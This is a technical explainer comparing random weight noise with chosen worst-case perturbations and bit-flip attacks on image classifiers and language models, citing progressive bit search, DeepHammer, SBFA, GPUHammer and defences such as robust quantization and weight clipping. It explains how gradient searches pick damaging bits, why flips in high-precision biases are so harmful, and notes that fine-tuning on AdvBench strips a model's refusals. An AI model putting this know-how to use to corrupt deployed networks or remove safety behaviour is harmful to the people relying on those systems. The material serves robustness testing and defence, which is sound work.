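An eigenvalue is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the weights. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, rescaled a ResNet-18 without affecting its robustness. The network's largest eigenvalue was 1,990 originally, 505 after they doubled the weights, and 7,936 after they halved them. Doubling the weights makes a change of fixed length half as large in relative terms, which cuts the curvature to about a quarter. As with noise, setting the budget as a fraction of the length of each layer's weight vector avoids this problem.

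### Uniform noise and a limit on each weight

Uniform noise between −a and a has a natural counterpart in the worst change with the same L-infinity limit. To raise the gradient term as far as possible, an attacker moves every weight by the full a, upwards where its gradient entry is positive and downwards where it is negative. The term then equals a × Σ|gᵢ|. A uniform draw has variance a²/3, so the typical gradient term under noise is a‖g‖/√3. The ratio is

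√3 × Σ|gᵢ| / ‖g‖

The ratio depends on how evenly the gradient spreads over the weights. If all gradient entries have the same magnitude, the ratio is √(3d), or about 5,700 for 11 million weights and 155,000 for 8 billion. If the entries follow a bell curve, the figures are about 4,600 and 124,000. If a single weight accounts for nearly the whole gradient, the ratio is only √3. The factor √3 arises because the attacker changes every weight by the full limit, which makes the worst change √3 times as long as the noise.

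For curvature, uniform noise adds an average of a²/6 times the sum of the eigenvalues. The worst change has no simple formula, but it adds at most ½a²dλ_max, which is 3λ_max/λ_avg times the average for noise.

Sun and colleagues tested a closely related pair of changes, one random and one gradient-based. The random change moved every weight up or down at random by the full limit, so it matched the gradient-based change in both L2 length and L-infinity size. They used the image classifier ResNet-34 and a Transformer that translates German into English. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human one.

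| Change to each weight | ResNet-34 accuracy, random signs | ResNet-34 accuracy, gradient signs | BLEU, random signs | BLEU, gradient signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.5% | 72.5% | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| 0.0001 | within 0.1 of normal | 62.2% | within 0.1 of normal | 35.2 |
| 0.001 | within 0.1 of normal | 22.2% | within 0.1 of normal | 33.6 |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% | 34.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

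At 0.001, a tester who used only random signs would have concluded that ResNet-34 was unaffected, but another change of the same size lowered its accuracy by 50 percentage points.

But the gap in size is much smaller than √d. Random changes of 0.01 did almost as much damage to ResNet-34 as gradient-based changes of 0.001, so the gap was roughly a factor of ten. One reason is that Sun and colleagues computed the gradient only once, at the original weights. That direction is no longer the best one over a longer distance, so their method underestimates the worst case.

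Another test limited the number of weights that could change. Moving 100 randomly chosen weights of ResNet-34 by 1 each, in random directions, had no visible effect on accuracy, but moving the 100 weights with the largest gradient entries by the same amount reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

### Where the expansion stops being valid

The gradient alone is reliable only over very short distances. Sun and colleagues prove that for a smooth, convex loss, the damage from their gradient-based change approaches the true maximum as the length of the change shrinks to zero. With an L2 budget, the relative error grows in proportion to the length times the greatest curvature, divided by ‖g‖. That quantity is 10 in the worked example, where the curvature term is five times the gradient term. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the theorem applies only roughly to real networks.

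The full expansion stays accurate for larger changes, but it assumes that the curvature is the same over the whole change. A tester can check this by doubling the size of the noise, which should roughly quadruple the average rise in loss. If the loss rises by much more than that or levels off, the expansion no longer describes the network. The expansion applies only to loss, not to accuracy, which moves in jumps as individual answers change and can't fall below zero.

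The square root of d appeared earlier in research on noise added to inputs. For a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that the tolerable random noise was at least 15 times as large as the smallest harmful change. The square root of 2,500 is 50, but the paper's noise limit allows only 1% of draws to change the label, which lowers the ratio.

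Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, explain the effect geometrically. Suppose an image with d pixel values lies at a distance D from a flat boundary between two classes. A step in a random direction typically moves the image towards the boundary by only about 1/√d of the step's length, so noise must have a length of about D√d to cross it.

They also considered an attacker who can choose the worst change only within a random subspace of m dimensions, and the factor becomes √(d/m). With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change only ten times longer than with full control. The gradient term for weights behaves similarly. If the gradient is evenly spread, the part of it on a random 1% of the weights is a tenth as long as the whole, so an attacker limited to those weights needs a change ten times longer. With 11 million weights, that change is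 still about 330 times shorter than noise with the same effect.

Fawzi and colleagues' estimates apply to curved boundaries only if they are nearly flat. For a single random direction, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5d times the distance D. The estimates closely matched real image classifiers. But d is about 150,000 for a typical photograph fed to a classifier and 11 million for the weights of ResNet-18. The condition is therefore much stricter for weights, and the success with images is weak evidence that weights satisfy it.

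Where the expansion is accurate, a noise test puts some limit on the worst case. If noise of length r does little harm and no eigenvalue is negative, a worst-case change of length r/√d should also do little harm. That length equals σ, the noise on one weight. For example, if a network tolerates noise of 0.003 on every weight, the calculation covers worst-case changes with a total length of 0.003 across all the weights. The limit fails if the loss has a narrow spike nearby that random draws almost never hit.

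### Searching for the worst change

Testers usually look for the worst change with projected gradient ascent. It repeatedly moves the weights uphill on the loss and returns them to the budget whenever they leave it:

1. Choose a budget ε and a representative set of examples.
2. Start from the original weights (δ = 0) or from a random change within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed weights, w + δ.
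4. Move δ a short step along that gradient.
5. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. With an L-infinity limit, clip each entry instead.
6. Repeat from step 3, and keep the most harmful change found.
7. Start again from other random changes.

For an L2 budget, steps 3 to 5 amount to

δ ← Π[ δ + η × ∇L(w + δ) / ‖∇L(w + δ)‖ ]

where η is the step length and Π is the projection back to the budget. A random start is useful because the gradient at the original weights may be almost zero and give little guidance.

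*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) limits the change in each layer to a fraction of the length of that layer's weights. The paper uses a single step during training, where five or ten steps brought almost no further benefit. A damage test needs more steps because, as Li and colleagues point out, the approximation behind a single gradient step fails as the allowed change gets larger.

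The result is only a lower bound on the possible damage. A neural network's loss can have many peaks within the budget, and the search may end at a minor one. Steps that are too large can jump over a narrow peak, and a search with too few steps can stop short of it. The search also maximizes the loss, which isn't always the quantity that matters, because a huge loss on a few examples can raise the average without changing many answers. Finding a change that ruins the network proves that it is vulnerable at that budget, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is safe.

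A corrupted chip uses the same wrong weights for every input, so the search should be for a single change that harms the whole test set. A change computed from a few examples may not harm others. *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) studied a training method that computes a harmful change from a small batch of images and then trains on the changed weights. When the change was computed on one batch and the training used another, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 78.3%, about the same as with ordinary training. The paper suggests that a change computed on one batch can become meaningless noise on another.

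### Measured gaps in ResNet-18

Three studies measured the gap on versions of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Two used networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes) and measured the loss on such images.

| Study | Random noise | Worst-case search | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2024) | similar loss | similar loss | about 100 times |
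| *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* | clear rise in loss only when as long as the weights | much higher loss at 0.5% of the weights' length | 200 times |
| Stutz and colleagues | loss up by 1.21 at 50% of the weights' length | loss up by 6.48 at 0.075% | 667 times |

In the experiment by Stutz and colleagues, the shorter change did over five times as much damage, so the difference in length for equal damage would be larger than 667. However, they searched for a separate weight change for each batch of images. A single change for all images would probably do less damage.

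All the ratios are below the 3,300 that the gradient term alone would give. This fits the curvature calculation, in which the ratio is at most √d. But noise half as long as the weight vector is far too large for the expansion to be reliable, so the agreement is only rough.

Stutz and colleagues' results also show that testing with noise can rank networks in the wrong order. Two of their networks used weight clipping, which limits the size of the weights, and AutoAugment, which varies the training images.

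| Training method | Rise in loss under noise | Rise in loss in the worst-case search |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| AutoAugment | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Baseline | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Weight clipping did slightly better than AutoAugment under noise, but its worst-case damage was more than six times as large. The team warns that the worst-case measure is more sensitive to the chosen budget and so harder to compare between methods. Even so, a gap this wide is a good reason not to use a noise test to choose the network safest from an attacker.

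### A basin and a cliff in language models

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison on the chat versions of three much larger models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. It tests them on general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and safety (AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse).

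The random test moved the weights in steps along a single direction drawn from a Gaussian. The worst-case test used gradient steps to search for the most harmful direction, then rescaled the result to the length of the noise.

Under noise, performance formed what the team calls a basin, staying almost constant up to a certain distance and then collapsing. Qwen2.5-7B kept its scores of 84% in mathematics and 76% in general knowledge up to a standard deviation of 0.0015. Its programming score declined more gradually:

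| Noise on each weight (σ) | Total length | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88% |
| 0.001 | 84 | 89% |
| 0.002 | 167 | 86% |
| 0.003 | 251 | 80% |
| 0.004 | 335 | 74% |
| 0.005 | 418 | 45% |
| 0.006 | 502 | 0% |

There was no basin in the worst direction. All three models had already reached their lowest scores on every test at the smallest step plotted, so their curves coincide.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues moved a model's original weights along the direction toward its fine-tuned weights. The direction of an official Qwen update, which they treat as similar to the original training, gave a basin much like the one under noise. The basin was narrower and steeper for Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that differed more from the original data. Moving along the direction produced by ten training steps on AdvBench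 quickly destroyed the model's safety but left its other abilities intact. The worst direction therefore depends on which ability the tester measures, and a search that maximizes general errors could miss a change that only removes refusals.

The basin is flat partly because each answer is scored as right or wrong, so a model can lose much of its confidence before any score changes. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by the probabilities it gave to text, the loss rose smoothly from the start. They argue that the basin is more than an effect of thresholds, because noise often changed the wording of a refusal without changing its meaning. Even so, also recording a continuous measure such as perplexity would give testers earlier warning of damage.

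The edge of the basin is also uncertain. Along the direction with reported scores, Qwen2.5-7B's safety score was constant only up to σ = 0.001. In a separate test on many random directions, over 90% of directions kept a perfect safety score at σ = 0.01, with 99% confidence. These results are hard to reconcile, and a cautious tester would use the smaller σ. Even at 0.01, the result allows for failures in up to 10% of directions, almost twice the failure rate of OPT-125M under random bit flips.

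The worst-case plot shows that harmful changes exist, but not how short they can be. The noise scores come in steps of 0.0005, equivalent to a length of about 42 for 7 billion weights. If the worst-case plot uses the same steps, it has no points between zero and 42. For a model that tolerates noise of σ = 0.003, the second-order calculation covers worst-case changes only up to a length of 0.003. The shortest harmful change could then have any length between 0.003 and 42, a 14,000-fold range. The study also proves a guarantee for changes up to a length of about 0.01, but it applies to the model's average performance under noise.

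The fine-tuning distances narrow this range only slightly. The official Qwen update moved the weights by 152, training on Alpaca moved them by 0.25 or 3.14 depending on the learning rate, and one run on AdvBench moved them by 0.071. The team lists these distances without safety scores, so they don't show whether a change of 0.071 was enough to remove the refusals. A plot with logarithmic steps, starting well below 0.01, would show this directly.

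Larger models had wider basins, measured as noise per weight. Qwen2.5-0.5B had hardly any basin, while the 32-billion-parameter version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. Since √d also roughly doubles between those two sizes, the larger model tolerated random changes about four times as long in total. Wider basins help against random errors but not necessarily against attacks, because the possible advantage of a chosen direction, √d, also grows with the model.

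### Why training radii are not damage thresholds

Researchers also add noise or worst-case changes to weights during training, mostly to make networks more accurate on new data. At each training step, the worst-case method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), moves the weights a distance ρ along the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The random method replaces the first move with random noise.

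The random noise moves the weights much farther, relative to their length, than SAM's perturbation does. In the earlier of their two papers, Li and colleagues tried values of ρ from 0.01 to 0.5 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. A typical choice is 0.05 or 0.10, while the weights had a length of about 80 at the start of training. In the later paper, the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 1% of the length of its filter. For a filter with 4,608 weights, the total noise is 68% as long as the filter. The best ρ for SAM in that paper was 0.2, about 0.25% of the length of all the weights.

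Both methods raised accuracy by similar amounts, from 78.1% with ordinary training to 80.5% with SAM and 80.2% with noise. The team chose noise of 68% and a SAM change of 0.25% because these settings gave the best accuracy with intact weights, and the network could adapt to them throughout training. The two figures therefore don't show how much noise or worst-case change the finished network tolerates. SAM also takes only a single gradient step on one batch, so its change is not the worst within the radius and may not harm accuracy on other images.

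Larger radii often fail because training stops working. Li and colleagues derive an upper bound on the average gradient size during training with noise. One term in the bound is proportional to σ²d, the squared length of the noise, and doesn't shrink however long training continues. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports the same problem in practice. Worst-case changes of 0.1% to 1% of the weights' length improved robustness to altered images, but at 2% the network fitted even its training images less well. Random noise brought almost no benefit up to 30% and began to do harm at 60%. These limits show how much disturbance training can handle, not how much damage a finished network can survive.

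Training with noise can also improve average curvature more than worst curvature. Chen and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 127 million weights, then added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.035. The loss rose least after training with noise, from 3.11 to 3.52, compared with 3.08 to 5.01 after SAM with a large radius and 3.05 to 7.41 after ordinary training. But when Li and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks, the ones trained with noise had a much larger top eigenvalue than the SAM network, even though they looked flatter along random directions.

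## Comparing random bit flips with chosen ones

Faulty memory changes only a few bits, so for stored integers it is natural to limit the corruption by the number of flipped bits. The worst case is the most harmful set of that many bits. An 8-bit ResNet-18 has 93.5 million bits, which form about 4 × 10¹⁵ pairs. Evaluators can't test every set, so they use the gradient to narrow the choice.

### How evaluators search for harmful flips

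Rakin and colleagues introduced the standard method, progressive bit search, in 2019. Suppose a flip changes a weight by Δw, and g is that weight's entry in the gradient. The loss then rises by roughly

g × Δw

In an 8-bit weight, the bit's place value fixes the size of Δw, and the stored bit fixes its direction. About half of all flips would therefore lower the loss, and the search ignores them. It runs as follows:

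1. Take a small sample of inputs and record the intact network's answers.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, measured against those answers, and estimate the effect of flipping each bit.
3. In each layer, flip the most promising bit, measure the loss and restore the bit.
4. Return to the layer where the loss rose most and make that flip permanent.
5. Recompute the gradient on the damaged network and repeat until accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

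The trial flips in step 3 are necessary because a sign-bit flip moves a weight by 128 steps, which is often too far for the gradient to be reliable. ResNet-18 has about 20 layers with weights, so each permanent flip takes about 20 trials instead of 93.5 million.

The evaluator needs the weights and some typical inputs, but not the correct labels. Rakin and colleagues used 128 or 256 images, and 16 worked almost as well.

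The search picks one flip at a time, so it may miss a smaller set that does the same damage. If it breaks a network with 13 flips, fewer might also be enough.

### From thirteen flips to one

The 13 flips that ruined ResNet-18 were typical of the 2019 results. Among other 8-bit networks trained on ImageNet, it took 11 flips to ruin ResNet-34 or ResNet-50, and 17 to ruin AlexNet, which has 489 million bits. For ResNet-20, trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, it took between 7 and 17, depending on which images the search used. Storing the weights in four or six bits instead of eight made no consistent difference to the number of flips.

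A year later, *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) used between 2 and 24 chosen bit flips to ruin the accuracy of 12 combinations of network and dataset, including two for recognizing spoken commands. Two flips lowered the accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier, from 72.0% to 0.2%. By contrast, 100 random flips lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though that network has only about two million bits.

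Accuracy stopped falling near the level of random guessing because the same damaged weights process every input. Yao and colleagues noticed that their damaged networks assigned almost every input to the same class. When they searched for bits to flip using images from a single class, 18 flips made ResNet-20 assign 99.6% of all test images to that class.

Language models were even more fragile. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest change a single flip could make to the weight while keeping it within its layer's normal range. This limit excluded the enormous values that flipping a top exponent bit usually produces. They then tested the 100 highest-scoring candidates one at a time. The whole process took about 18 minutes on one GPU for Qwen3-14B.

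In bfloat16, flipping a single bit reduced each model's score on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, to zero. The table counts the critical bits, those that when flipped alone pushed the score below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | MMLU score before (bfloat16) | Critical bits found, bfloat16 | Critical bits found, 8-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 53 | 2 |
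| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 52 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72% | 22 | none |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 40 | 2 |

These are minimum counts, since each search tried only 100 single flips. They also show no clear trend with model size.

Storing weights as 8-bit integers helped but didn't remove the problem. When Guo and colleagues restricted the search to the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test, and the other three took three to seven. An 8-bit model also keeps some numbers in floating point, and when the search included those, one flip was always enough.

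Guo and colleagues report the best of three runs, each scored on 100 questions. This is enough to show that a destructive bit exists, because a model that normally answers 70 of 100 questions correctly would not score zero by chance, but it is a poor way to measure average damage. The scores fell below the level expected from guessing because only exact matches counted as correct, so the damaged models had probably stopped producing valid answers. The damage also carried over to other tasks. Flips found with MMLU reduced Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to zero on school mathematics, and cut their scores on easy science questions from around 80% to 32% and 41%.

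The same experiments show that the number of flips needed to break a network depends heavily on the search used to find them. When Guo and colleagues ran a version of progressive bit search on an 8-bit Llama-3-8B, it took three flips to bring the MMLU score to zero. Their own search found 39 bits for which flipping any single one could push the score below the level of random guessing. A high flip count from one search is therefore weak evidence that a network is hard to break.

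Qwen3-14B stores about 237 billion bits in bfloat16, so a random flip would hit one of the 40 known critical bits about once in six billion tries. Random flips in bfloat16 still aren't safe, because one in 16 hits a weight's top exponent bit. The 8-bit models allow a cleaner comparison. Based on the earlier random tests, about 115 of Qwen2.5-7B's 52 billion bits would be critical.

### Random flips in a sensitive place

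A random flip confined to a part of the network known to be sensitive falls between a uniformly random flip and a carefully chosen one. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) tested such flips on ten models with 8-bit weights: five image classifiers, a spoken-command classifier called DS-CNN, and four language models.

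Networks like these keep a few numbers at higher precision. The classifiers store their biases, the constants added to each neuron's total, as 32-bit integers, and the language models keep their normalization weights in floating point. The 8-bit weights still make up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the classifiers' bits and more than 99.96% of the language models' bits.

Abumandour and colleagues first flipped up to 64 bits drawn uniformly from all the stored parameters. Median accuracy hardly changed on most of the models. The language models' accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in at most 12.5% of runs. DS-CNN's did so in 33.4%, probably because about one in ten random flips hit its 32-bit values, which hold 9.7% of its bits.

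Random flips did far more damage when the team drew them only from the high-precision values. In ResNet-18, one such flip lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, compared with 0 for a random flip in the 8-bit weights. A flip in a high-precision value typically changed 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth, while a flip in a weight changed 1% of them. For every classifier, accuracy fell to chance within 32 high-precision flips in at least 89.8% of runs. For the language models, it fell to chance within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs.

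On four of the classifiers, a median of 2 to 4 random flips in the 32-bit values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while progressive bit search, which uses gradients to choose bits, needed 6 to 19 flips. Someone who knew only where the high-precision values were could therefore do more damage per flip than someone who knew every weight and searched for the best bits. However, Rakin and colleagues designed their search for quantized weights, and a gradient search that also covered the biases would presumably need even fewer flips.

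Some arithmetic shows why the biases are so sensitive. A neuron adds up the products of its 8-bit weights and 8-bit inputs in a 32-bit total, and the bias uses the same units as that total. Flipping a weight's sign bit changes the weight by 128 steps. If the input is at most 255 steps, the total changes by at most

128 × 255 = 32,640 units

Flipping one bit in a weight can change the neuron's total by at most 32,640 units. Flipping bit k of the bias changes it by 2ᵏ units, whatever the input, which is more than 32,640 for bits 15 to 31. Those are 17 of the 32 bits, so more than half of all random flips in a bias change the total more than any single weight flip could. Flipping the bias's top bit changes the total by about 66,000 times as much as the worst weight flip.

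The network then clips each neuron's output to the 8-bit range, which limits the error. But Abumandour and colleagues point out that a flip in a high bias bit keeps the whole channel at one end of that range for every input.

A budget that counts flips doesn't show this difference, because a flip in a bias counts the same as a flip in a weight. Knowing the region mattered more here than knowing the exact bit, because almost any flip there caused a large change.

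The language models needed more flips, up to a median of 24, because most bits of a floating-point number are mantissa bits and flipping those has little effect. If the high-precision values are 32-bit floats, 64 random flips hit at least one top exponent bit 87% of the time. That is close to the lowest success rate among the language models, 81.5%, so the top exponent bit may account for most of the collapses.

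Damage to high-precision values can't account for all the failures under uniform flips. These values hold less than 0.04% of a language model's bits, so 64 uniform flips would hit any of them in at most about 2.5% of runs. In the model that collapsed in 12.5% of runs, most of the failures must have started inside the quantized weight data. Errors in the quantization steps stored there are a likely cause, since an error in one step rescales a whole block of weights.

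A region also stays useful for longer than a list of bits computed from the gradient, which goes out of date when the owner trains the network further. Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned the six classifiers for 50 rounds and flipped up to four random high-precision bits per round. The fine-tuning changed up to 40.1% of the 8-bit weights. Four of the networks still fell to chance accuracy in every run. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered part of their accuracy between flips, but still fell from about 95% to averages of 16.4% and 24.6%.

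Random tests should sample the high-precision values separately. A test limited to the 8-bit weights can't find these failures, and one that samples uniformly from all bits will often miss them.

### Why chosen flips do more damage

A chosen flip can do more damage than a random one because it hits a more important bit of the weight or a more important weight. Several chosen flips can also reinforce one another. The linear estimate behind the search gives a rough size for each effect. Random flips push the loss up and down about equally often, so the typical total effect of n flips grows with √n. Chosen flips all push it up, so their total grows with n. Dividing the second by the first gives

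gap ≈ (chosen flip size / typical flip size) × (chosen gradient / typical gradient) × √n

The table applies this to the 13 flips in ResNet-18.

| Cause of the gap | Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Which bit | 2.45 | top bit compared with the root-mean-square random flip |
| Which weight | about 5 | largest 13 of 11.7 million gradient entries, if the entries follow a bell curve |
| How the flips combine | 3.6 | √13 |

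These factors multiply to make the chosen flips about 44 times as harmful as 13 random ones. The factor for the weight is the least certain, and it could be much larger if a few weights have unusually large gradient entries. The formula also treats the flips as independent and assumes the loss rises linearly, which is unrealistic for changes this large.

A random flip in an 8-bit weight has a root-mean-square size of 52.3 steps, because the squares of the eight place values average about 2,731. A top-bit flip moves the weight by 128 steps, or 2.45 times as much, and attack searches favour that bit. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) ran 3,700 attacks on 8-bit image classifiers using three search methods. Of the roughly 158,000 changes, 80.4% hit the top bit, compared with the 12.5% expected from random flips. In 4-bit networks, 71.4% of changes hit the top bit.

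Top-bit flips explain little of the difference in damage between random and chosen flips. A hundred random flips include 12.5 top-bit flips on average, almost as many as the chosen set of 13 could contain, but they lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.6 points in the test by Rakin and colleagues.

The random change was also at least as large by the other two measures, L2 length and the largest change to a single weight. If every layer has the same quantization step, a hundred random flips have a typical L2 length of 523 steps, while 13 top-bit flips have a length of 462. The largest change to a single weight is almost certain to be at least 128 steps in both cases. Equalizing the lengths would therefore not remove the gap between their effects.

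Abumandour and colleagues tested this more directly. One attack they ran, B3FA, flips only the sign bits of the largest weights in the filters with the largest weights. With up to 32 flips, it reduced only one of the six classifiers, ResNet8, to the accuracy of guessing, and in no more than 2% of runs. Flipping the right bit of a large weight is not enough if the network doesn't depend heavily on that weight.

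The choice of bit matters much more in floating point. Flipping the sign bit is relatively harmless because it changes a weight by only twice its size. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen-1.8B still had 94% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive after 500 sign-bit flips chosen with the gradient. When the experiment allowed flips in other bits, one flip reduced accuracy to zero.

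The earlier test by Sun and colleagues on 100 weights of ResNet-34 comes closest to isolating the effect of which weights are changed. Every weight moved by the same amount, and the damage was visible only when the weights were chosen by gradient. The directions of the changes also differed, so the test doesn't fully isolate the choice of weights.

The damage also depends on which layer the flips are in. When Rakin and colleagues limited the search to the first layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, 20 flips reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, no better than guessing. With 20 flips in the last layer, its accuracy was still 85%. They suggest that an early error grows as later layers multiply it. In their ResNets, by contrast, the chosen flips were spread more evenly across the layers.

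In language models, the critical bits cluster, but their location varies between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, many were in a single weight matrix of the second layer. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix and searched again, they found 18 more bits that could each break the model when flipped alone, mostly in the corresponding matrix of the first layer. In Gemma-3-12B, the clusters were in layers 11 to 17.

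Yao and colleagues found that a single flip in a quantized weight caused no visible loss of accuracy 99% of the time, so breaking their image classifiers usually took several flips whose effects combined. Recomputing the gradient after every flip makes it possible to find such a set, because each new flip adds to the damage already done. To their surprise, they also found that flipping extra bits alongside the chosen ones reduced the damage, which could happen if the extra flips push some of the outputs back towards the right answer.

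Many different combinations of bit flips can reduce a network to guessing. Yao and colleagues list three that did so for VGG-16, with 13, 18 and 20 bits and no bit in common. Of these 51 bits, 45 occupy the same position within their byte, presumably the sign bit.

In the language models, one flip was often enough. In those cases √n equals 1 and there are no other flips to combine with, so the gap between random and chosen flips comes entirely from the choice of bit and weight.

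### Which bits an attacker can actually flip

These worst cases may be unrealistic, because real attackers can't flip any bit they like. Only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, and an attacker is limited to the ones in the victim's machine. A search over all 93.5 million bits of ResNet-18 may therefore find a set that no attacker could flip.

Yao and colleagues answered part of this objection in 2020 by building the limit into their search. They mapped the weak cells in an ordinary computer's memory, then limited the search to bits that those cells could flip, with at most one flip in each 4-kilobyte block. They ran the resulting attacks on the real machine. The table compares their flip counts with the unrestricted ones from 2019.

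| 8-bit network on ImageNet | Flips needed, any bit allowed | Flips needed, only bits the memory could flip |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13 | 24 |
| ResNet-34 | 11 | 23 |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 23 |

The restriction roughly doubled the number of flips. The comparison slightly favors the restricted search, because Yao and colleagues report the smallest set they found, while Rakin and colleagues report the median of five runs.

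Yao and colleagues tested unusually weak memory, with about 600,000 cells that could flip. To imitate better memory, they repeated the search with only one in a thousand of those cells. The accuracy of AlexNet and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 still fell to the level of random guessing, but that of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 did not. ResNet-20 is so small that it occupies few blocks of memory, which gives the attacker few ways to match a useful bit with a weak cell. The objection therefore has some merit when weak cells are rare.

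Those experiments used CPU memory, but most large networks run on GPUs, which use a different kind of memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The memory had built-in Rowhammer protection, but error correction was off. They found only eight bits that would flip.

Lin and colleagues corrupted weights at random. In each attempt, they moved the network a random distance in memory, so that a different weight landed on a cell prone to bit flips. They made up to 50 attempts per network and reported the worst result. For image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights, eight attempts were enough to find a damaging flip.

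| Bit of the weight that flipped | Average accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit (two of the weak cells) | 71.3% | 0.1% |
| Mantissa bit (two other cells) | 71.3% | 71.2% |

Using one of the cells that hit the top exponent bit, the attacker took about eight attempts to cut accuracy by more than 99%. The attacker needed only a weak cell that lined up with that bit, not the gradient or a particular weight. In float16, the flip multiplies a weight by 65,536, so it does less harm when the weight is very close to zero, which may be why some attempts failed.

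This is a good reply to the objection for floating-point networks, but it has little relevance to 8-bit ones. An 8-bit weight has no exponent bit, and a flip in a random weight would usually have no effect. An attacker would have to match weak memory cells to carefully chosen weights, or target the high-precision values.

The result also depends on the GPU and how it is configured. Hu, Brown and colleagues point out in *GDDRHammer* that the experiment covered a single GPU and produced only eight flips. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. Their attack also requires the attacker's program to share the GPU's memory with the victim's. NVIDIA's option for dividing a GPU's memory between users and its confidential computing mode both prevent that.

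Error correction would have repaired the single flips. On the A6000, it uses 6.5% of the memory and slows machine learning programs by 3–10%, and it is normally switched off. It was enough to stop the GPU attacks known at the time, but it may not stop *GPUThor* (2026), an attack on GPUs with error correction switched on.

The objection is much weaker against an attacker who aims for a region. Abumandour and colleagues simulated memory in which only one bit in a hundred million could flip. An attacker who needs one exact bit has about a 0.3% chance of finding a weak cell for it, while one who can use any of the 32-bit values has at least a 94.8% chance of flipping a bit. In this memory, progressive bit search, B3FA and the method of Yao and colleagues never reduced any of the six classifiers to guessing. Random flips in the 32-bit values did so in up to 84% of runs.

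The team then attacked all ten models on a real server whose memory had the usual built-in countermeasure. Each model's median accuracy fell to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing.

An evaluator who has a map of the weak memory cells should restrict the search to bits that can flip in those cells. Without a map, the unrestricted search gives a cautious estimate for 8-bit weights. In that case, testing random flips in the high-precision values is more urgent, because an attacker can cause them with far less control over the memory.

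## Checking a defence against both kinds of fault

A defence that protects a network from random faults may do little against faults an attacker chooses, and a defence built to stop an attacker can make random faults more damaging. Finding out requires running both tests on the same protected network. Stutz and colleagues did this with four measures, which they combined step by step in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million weights. They also stored the biases and normalization parameters as 8-bit integers, so their tests covered bit flips in those values.

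### Rounding and clipping

Robust quantization changes only how weights are converted to integers. Each layer gets its own range, which need not be centred on zero. The integers are unsigned, and the program rounds to the nearest integer instead of dropping the fraction. At a bit error rate of 0.5%, the network misclassified 11.3% of the test images with robust quantization, compared with 24.8% with an ordinary format that also used one step size per layer.

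Rounding matters most when each weight can take only a few values. At a bit error rate of 0.05%, a 4-bit network got 90.4% of images wrong if the program dropped fractions and 5.8% if it rounded. Without bit errors, the two versions differed by half a percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

Weight clipping keeps every weight between −c and c throughout training. This helps because it changes how the network becomes confident. A classifier's loss keeps falling as its confidence grows, which requires a large gap between the score of the right class and the other scores. If no single weight can be large, the network can produce that gap only by using many weights at once. Smaller weights alone wouldn't help, as the earlier rescaling tests showed.

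Suppose a neuron's inputs all equal 1 and their weighted sum must reach 5. Ten inputs are enough if weights can be as large as 0.5, but it takes at least 50 if weights can't exceed 0.1. Flipping a weight's sign bit changes that weight by about the largest weight in the layer, so one flip changes the sum by about 10% with ten weights of 0.5 and about 2% with 50 weights of 0.1.

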